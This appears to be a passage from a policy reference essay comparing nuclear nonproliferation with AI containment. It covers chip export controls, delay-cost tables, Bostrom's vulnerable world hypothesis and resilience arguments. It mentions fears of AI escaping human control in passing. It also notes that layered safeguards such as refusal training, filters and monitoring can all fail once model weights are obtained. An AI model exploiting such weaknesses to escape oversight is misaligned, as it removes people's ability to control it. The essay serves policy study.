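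That agreement is probably stronger than their chip controls. Most people get a capability soonest when someone else releases it, and the agreement would prevent such releases. American and Chinese companies would both have to comply, and the paper argues that China has its own reasons to. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. But the agreement would work only until someone outside it could afford to train such a model.

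### A short, targeted delay

Toner accepts that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. She rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the sole solution. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years, so she opposes restrictions meant to last longer than that.

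She also criticizes some supporters of open-source AI for treating the argument as finished once they have shown that strict controls would be harsh and ineffective. The danger would remain, so she would delay wide access a little and act urgently in the meantime.

A short delay is worth little, however, if the defenses take decades. Toner concedes much of this objection. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if AI brought several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. But she argues that a given effort does more good if it goes into using the buffer to adapt than into restricting access. Nobody has measured this. The experience of 2026 supports a narrower claim, that a delay of about five months helped software companies with enough staff much more than it helped volunteer maintainers.

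Some of the disagreement comes from people arguing about one danger while worrying about another. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation fear AI systems escaping human control at least as much as they fear terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She is much less confident that society could adapt to losing control of AI, because it has never experienced anything similar.

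### Resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium. The main techniques are public, and well-funded rivals can catch up within months. A government determined to contain AI would therefore have to keep extending its controls, from chips to open-weight models and then to paid access over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of containment to say in advance where they would stop.

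A containment measure can be considered more extraordinary if it acts on predicted instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was severe, because the government issued it without new legislation and restricted customers who had done nothing wrong. Screening DNA orders is milder, since honest customers can still buy what they need.

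*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same two authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts resilience measures by how well they would work if its view of AI proved wrong. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protections help in any case. Releasing open models promotes competition and helps defenders, but the essay concedes that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends releasing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is hard to follow, because a government can stop future releases but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

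Supporters of containment can answer that it can use several barriers. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine identity checks, training models to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring. If four independent barriers each stopped 70 percent of attempts, fewer than 1 percent would get through. But these barriers are not independent, because all of them can fail once someone has a copy of the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan seem right that containment is brittle in this respect.

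Resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and companies to act, and its proponents admit that the US government is bad at coordinating them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) respond by proposing to reform institutions. The November essay announces a research organization called STABL and sorts views of AI by how seriously people take the technology and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects.

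Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles to rapid change. Some of the industry's critics agree, and conclude that slowing AI is the main way to stay safe. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to suit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. For example, they accept that clinical trials will slow the arrival of new drugs, and ask how to make the trials faster. They call resilience the most neglected defense and expect capable models to remain widely available. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo does not become the goal.

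This position supports short delays more than it first appears to. If organizations change slowly, hospitals and water companies will also be slow to adopt new defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to change, so extra months are most useful when attackers can act faster than defenders can respond.

### When no defense exists

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. A government that discovered this could close its physics departments and confiscate the materials, but someone abroad would find the same method and people would hide some of the materials. A few people would then destroy cities, and there might never be a defense against them.

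Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes fundamentally. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. At present, the police cannot reliably stop every small group in advance, countries cannot reliably cooperate when the stakes are highest, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly hurt them too. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

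Bostrom thinks ordinary containment would fail against the worst inventions. Secrecy lasts only until someone rediscovers the idea, and controls on materials don't work if the materials are everywhere. Threats of punishment don't deter people who don't care about being punished. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 in the world. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, because for many possible inventions the remaining people would be more than enough to do the damage.

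The general solution he describes combines near-total surveillance with a world authority strong enough to make every country take part. In his illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers intervene when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. A government might have to build the system before a dangerous discovery is made, because the discovery could leave only hours or days to respond.

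Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect dictators, punish unusual ways of living and leave the world with a single government that nobody could replace. He does not say whether the protection would be worth it. The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that Bostrom looked harder for new advantages of stronger government than for new dangers. Hanson was also skeptical that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he had seen no data showing it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by their lethality per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

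This is reasonable evidence about guns and bombs but much weaker evidence about pathogens, which can spread without further effort from the attacker. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the opposite possibility, a "Friendly World" in which technologies that make civilization's end nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. Nielsen thinks many arguments about catastrophic risk depend on which world people believe they live in. He notes that a danger depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Adaptation can therefore sometimes remove a vulnerability that looked permanent.

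Mirror bacteria may be the closest real example of a danger without a defense. Containing them would require far less than monitoring everyone, because nobody has made any and few laboratories could try. Bostrom favors targeted measures where they are enough, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### What a delay is worth

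The exposure formula can put a rough price on delay. The following extension is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Without containment, the exposure lasts max(0, A − B) months, where A is the adaptation time and B is the buffer. Suppose containment postpones the spread by D months but also slows defenders by S months, perhaps because some of them lose access to a useful model. The exposure becomes

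max(0, A + S − B − D).

While some exposure remains, containment removes D − S months of it. Suppose attackers cause $2 billion of harm in each exposed month.

| Situation | A | B | D | S | Months exposed without containment | Months exposed with containment | Harm avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders keep working at full speed | 18 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 | $8 billion |
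| Containment slows defenders a little | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 | $4 billion |
| Containment slows defenders a lot | 18 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | −$2 billion |
| Defenses would be ready in time anyway | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Containment lasts two years | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 | $24 billion |

A one-year delay would have saved as much as the two-year delay, so the second year of restriction would only have added costs. In the third situation, containment makes things worse because it delays defenders more than attackers.

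These savings don't include the value of the harmless uses that people lose. If unrestricted access would have brought them $1 billion of benefits a month, a four-month delay costs $4 billion. Containment then has a net benefit of $4 billion if it doesn't slow defenders, and breaks even if it slows them by two months. Staged access can reduce both the lost benefits and the delay to defenders, but only for the users who are given access.

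Containment has no benefit when A is no larger than B, because defenders would finish in time without it. If no defense is possible, A is effectively infinite, and a four-month delay postpones the harm by four months, after which it continues at the full rate. Suppose each exposed month carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe. If a four-month delay cuts the exposure from 12 months to 8, the total chance falls from about 11 percent to about 8 percent. If the exposure never ends, a catastrophe within a century is almost certain with or without the delay.

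The constant rate of harm is a simplification. Defenders usually protect the most important systems first, so the early months of exposure are probably the worst, and a delay removes those months. D is also uncertain because it depends on what competitors release.

### Conditions that favor containment

Several conditions make D large, S small or each month of exposure especially harmful. A choke point increases D the most, because officials can watch one scarce input instead of a whole population.

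The number of actors who already have the capability also matters. If each holder has a 10 percent yearly rate of releasing or leaking it, independently of the others, the average wait until it escapes is ten years with one holder and one year with ten. Containment is therefore easiest before the second and third laboratories develop it.

Each month of delay is worth more when a capability favors attackers, because defenders need longer to catch up and suffer more harm in the meantime. But if no one is building defenses during the delay, containment only postpones the exposure.

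Finally, AI controls work better when they target the frontier rather than a fixed capability. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips for three months, and the computing required falls tenfold a year. After two years, 100 chips could do it in the same time. Officials might be able to track every buyer of 10,000 advanced chips, but buyers of 100 include many ordinary companies and universities. If the rule applies to whoever trains the largest models, the number of companies to watch stays small.

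| Condition | Weapons-grade nuclear material | AI chips, to limit who trains the most advanced models | AI chips, to keep a known hacking ability from criminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choke point | Strong | Strong for now | Weak, since criminals can rent computers |
| Few capable actors | Yes | Yes, but in rival countries | No, once weights are public |
| Harm favors the attacker | Yes | Depends on the ability | Yes, where people cannot patch quickly |
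| Defenses under construction | Very few | Some | Yes |
| Target | Fixed, but the requirement has barely fallen | Frontier | Fixed, and the requirement keeps falling |

### Nuclear materials

Secrecy did not contain nuclear weapons for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom writes that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

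Controls on materials have lasted much longer. More than four-fifths of the money spent on the Manhattan Project went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude nuclear weapon would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. But there is no known easy way to produce plutonium, and governments control the supply. Enrichment plants and reactors are also large and expensive, which makes them hard to hide.

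In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries have agreed not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear materials. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. South Africa built several bombs and dismantled them.

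The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and others never wanted one. The controls also failed several times. Iraq pursued a secret weapons program while it belonged to the treaty, and inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's program, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

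Containing nuclear weapons has also taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay on resilience. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programs that turned out to have ended years earlier. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The controls also didn't remove the danger from countries that already had nuclear weapons, which together held about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

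Nuclear weapons are the best case for lasting containment. Missile defense was never good enough to make them harmless, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the failed American attempt to build such a shield in the 1980s. Because nobody knew how to build an adequate defense, restriction had to keep working for decades. It mostly did, because fissile material stayed difficult to make.

### Advanced AI chips

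AI chips have some of the same advantages. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. The United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

Hendrycks and colleagues would extend this system to track every high-end chip. Sellers would name each buyer and report resales, inspectors would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Chips could also determine which country they were in by timing signals from known places. A chip that crossed a forbidden border or missed a regular authorization would stop working. The paper presents these features as an imperfect supplement to inspections.

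The existing controls have leaked. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was taking place, according to PBS News. He said the company had complied with the rules. American policy has also changed. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

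The controls have not held back a given level of ability for long. Almost four years after the first restrictions, a Chinese company released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that compute and measured performance correlate at over 95 percent. This is a good reason to expect the largest training runs to produce the best models, but Kimi K2.5 showed that reaching last year's best ability can take less compute than it did last year.

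Chip controls have a better record when the goal is to keep a lead at the frontier, since the strongest models in late 2026 were American. It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. A country with more chips can also run more copies of a model, which could matter to an army or a large economy even when a rival's model is equally good.

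AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary opposing the comparison with uranium, accepts that chip controls can provide a window of time. It argues that the window will close because export limits give China a strong reason to build its own industry. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an AI system's value rises gradually with its performance. A few months' lead in AI is therefore useful but rarely decisive, unless a breakthrough gives the first holder a lasting advantage.

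The commentary and Toner suggest different uses for the chips as a choke point. Toner doubts that location checks would stop terrorists, but thinks such features might help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI, if engineers can make them work. Inspectors could plausibly watch the limited number of very large data centers involved.

### What restriction costs

Restricting AI blocks more harmless uses than restricting uranium does. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and few people need enriched uranium for anything else. AI is useful in almost every industry, so a rule that keeps a model from criminals may also keep it from a clinic, a small business or a security researcher. Officials can reduce this loss by restricting one hazardous function, such as help with making pathogens, and leaving the rest of the model available.

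Enforcing a rule takes more surveillance when more people could break it. Inspecting the largest data centers intrudes on a few companies, but checking what everyone runs at home would come much closer to the system Bostrom imagined. Lawmakers can sometimes limit the intrusion by targeting intent. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator proposed making it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

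Containment also concentrates power. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn that if a few companies control the strongest models, many products will depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows left many computers open to the same worms in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely enough to find safety problems. Governments also gain power over the companies. After Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web.

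Complacency is harder to see than the other drawbacks of containment, because its effects appear only when containment fails. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if a breakthrough suddenly makes dangerous models cheap to train, the damage will be much greater in a society that has relied on restriction. Officials have a political reason to rely too heavily on restriction. They can restrict a company with one order, as the US government did with Anthropic, while building defenses takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies.
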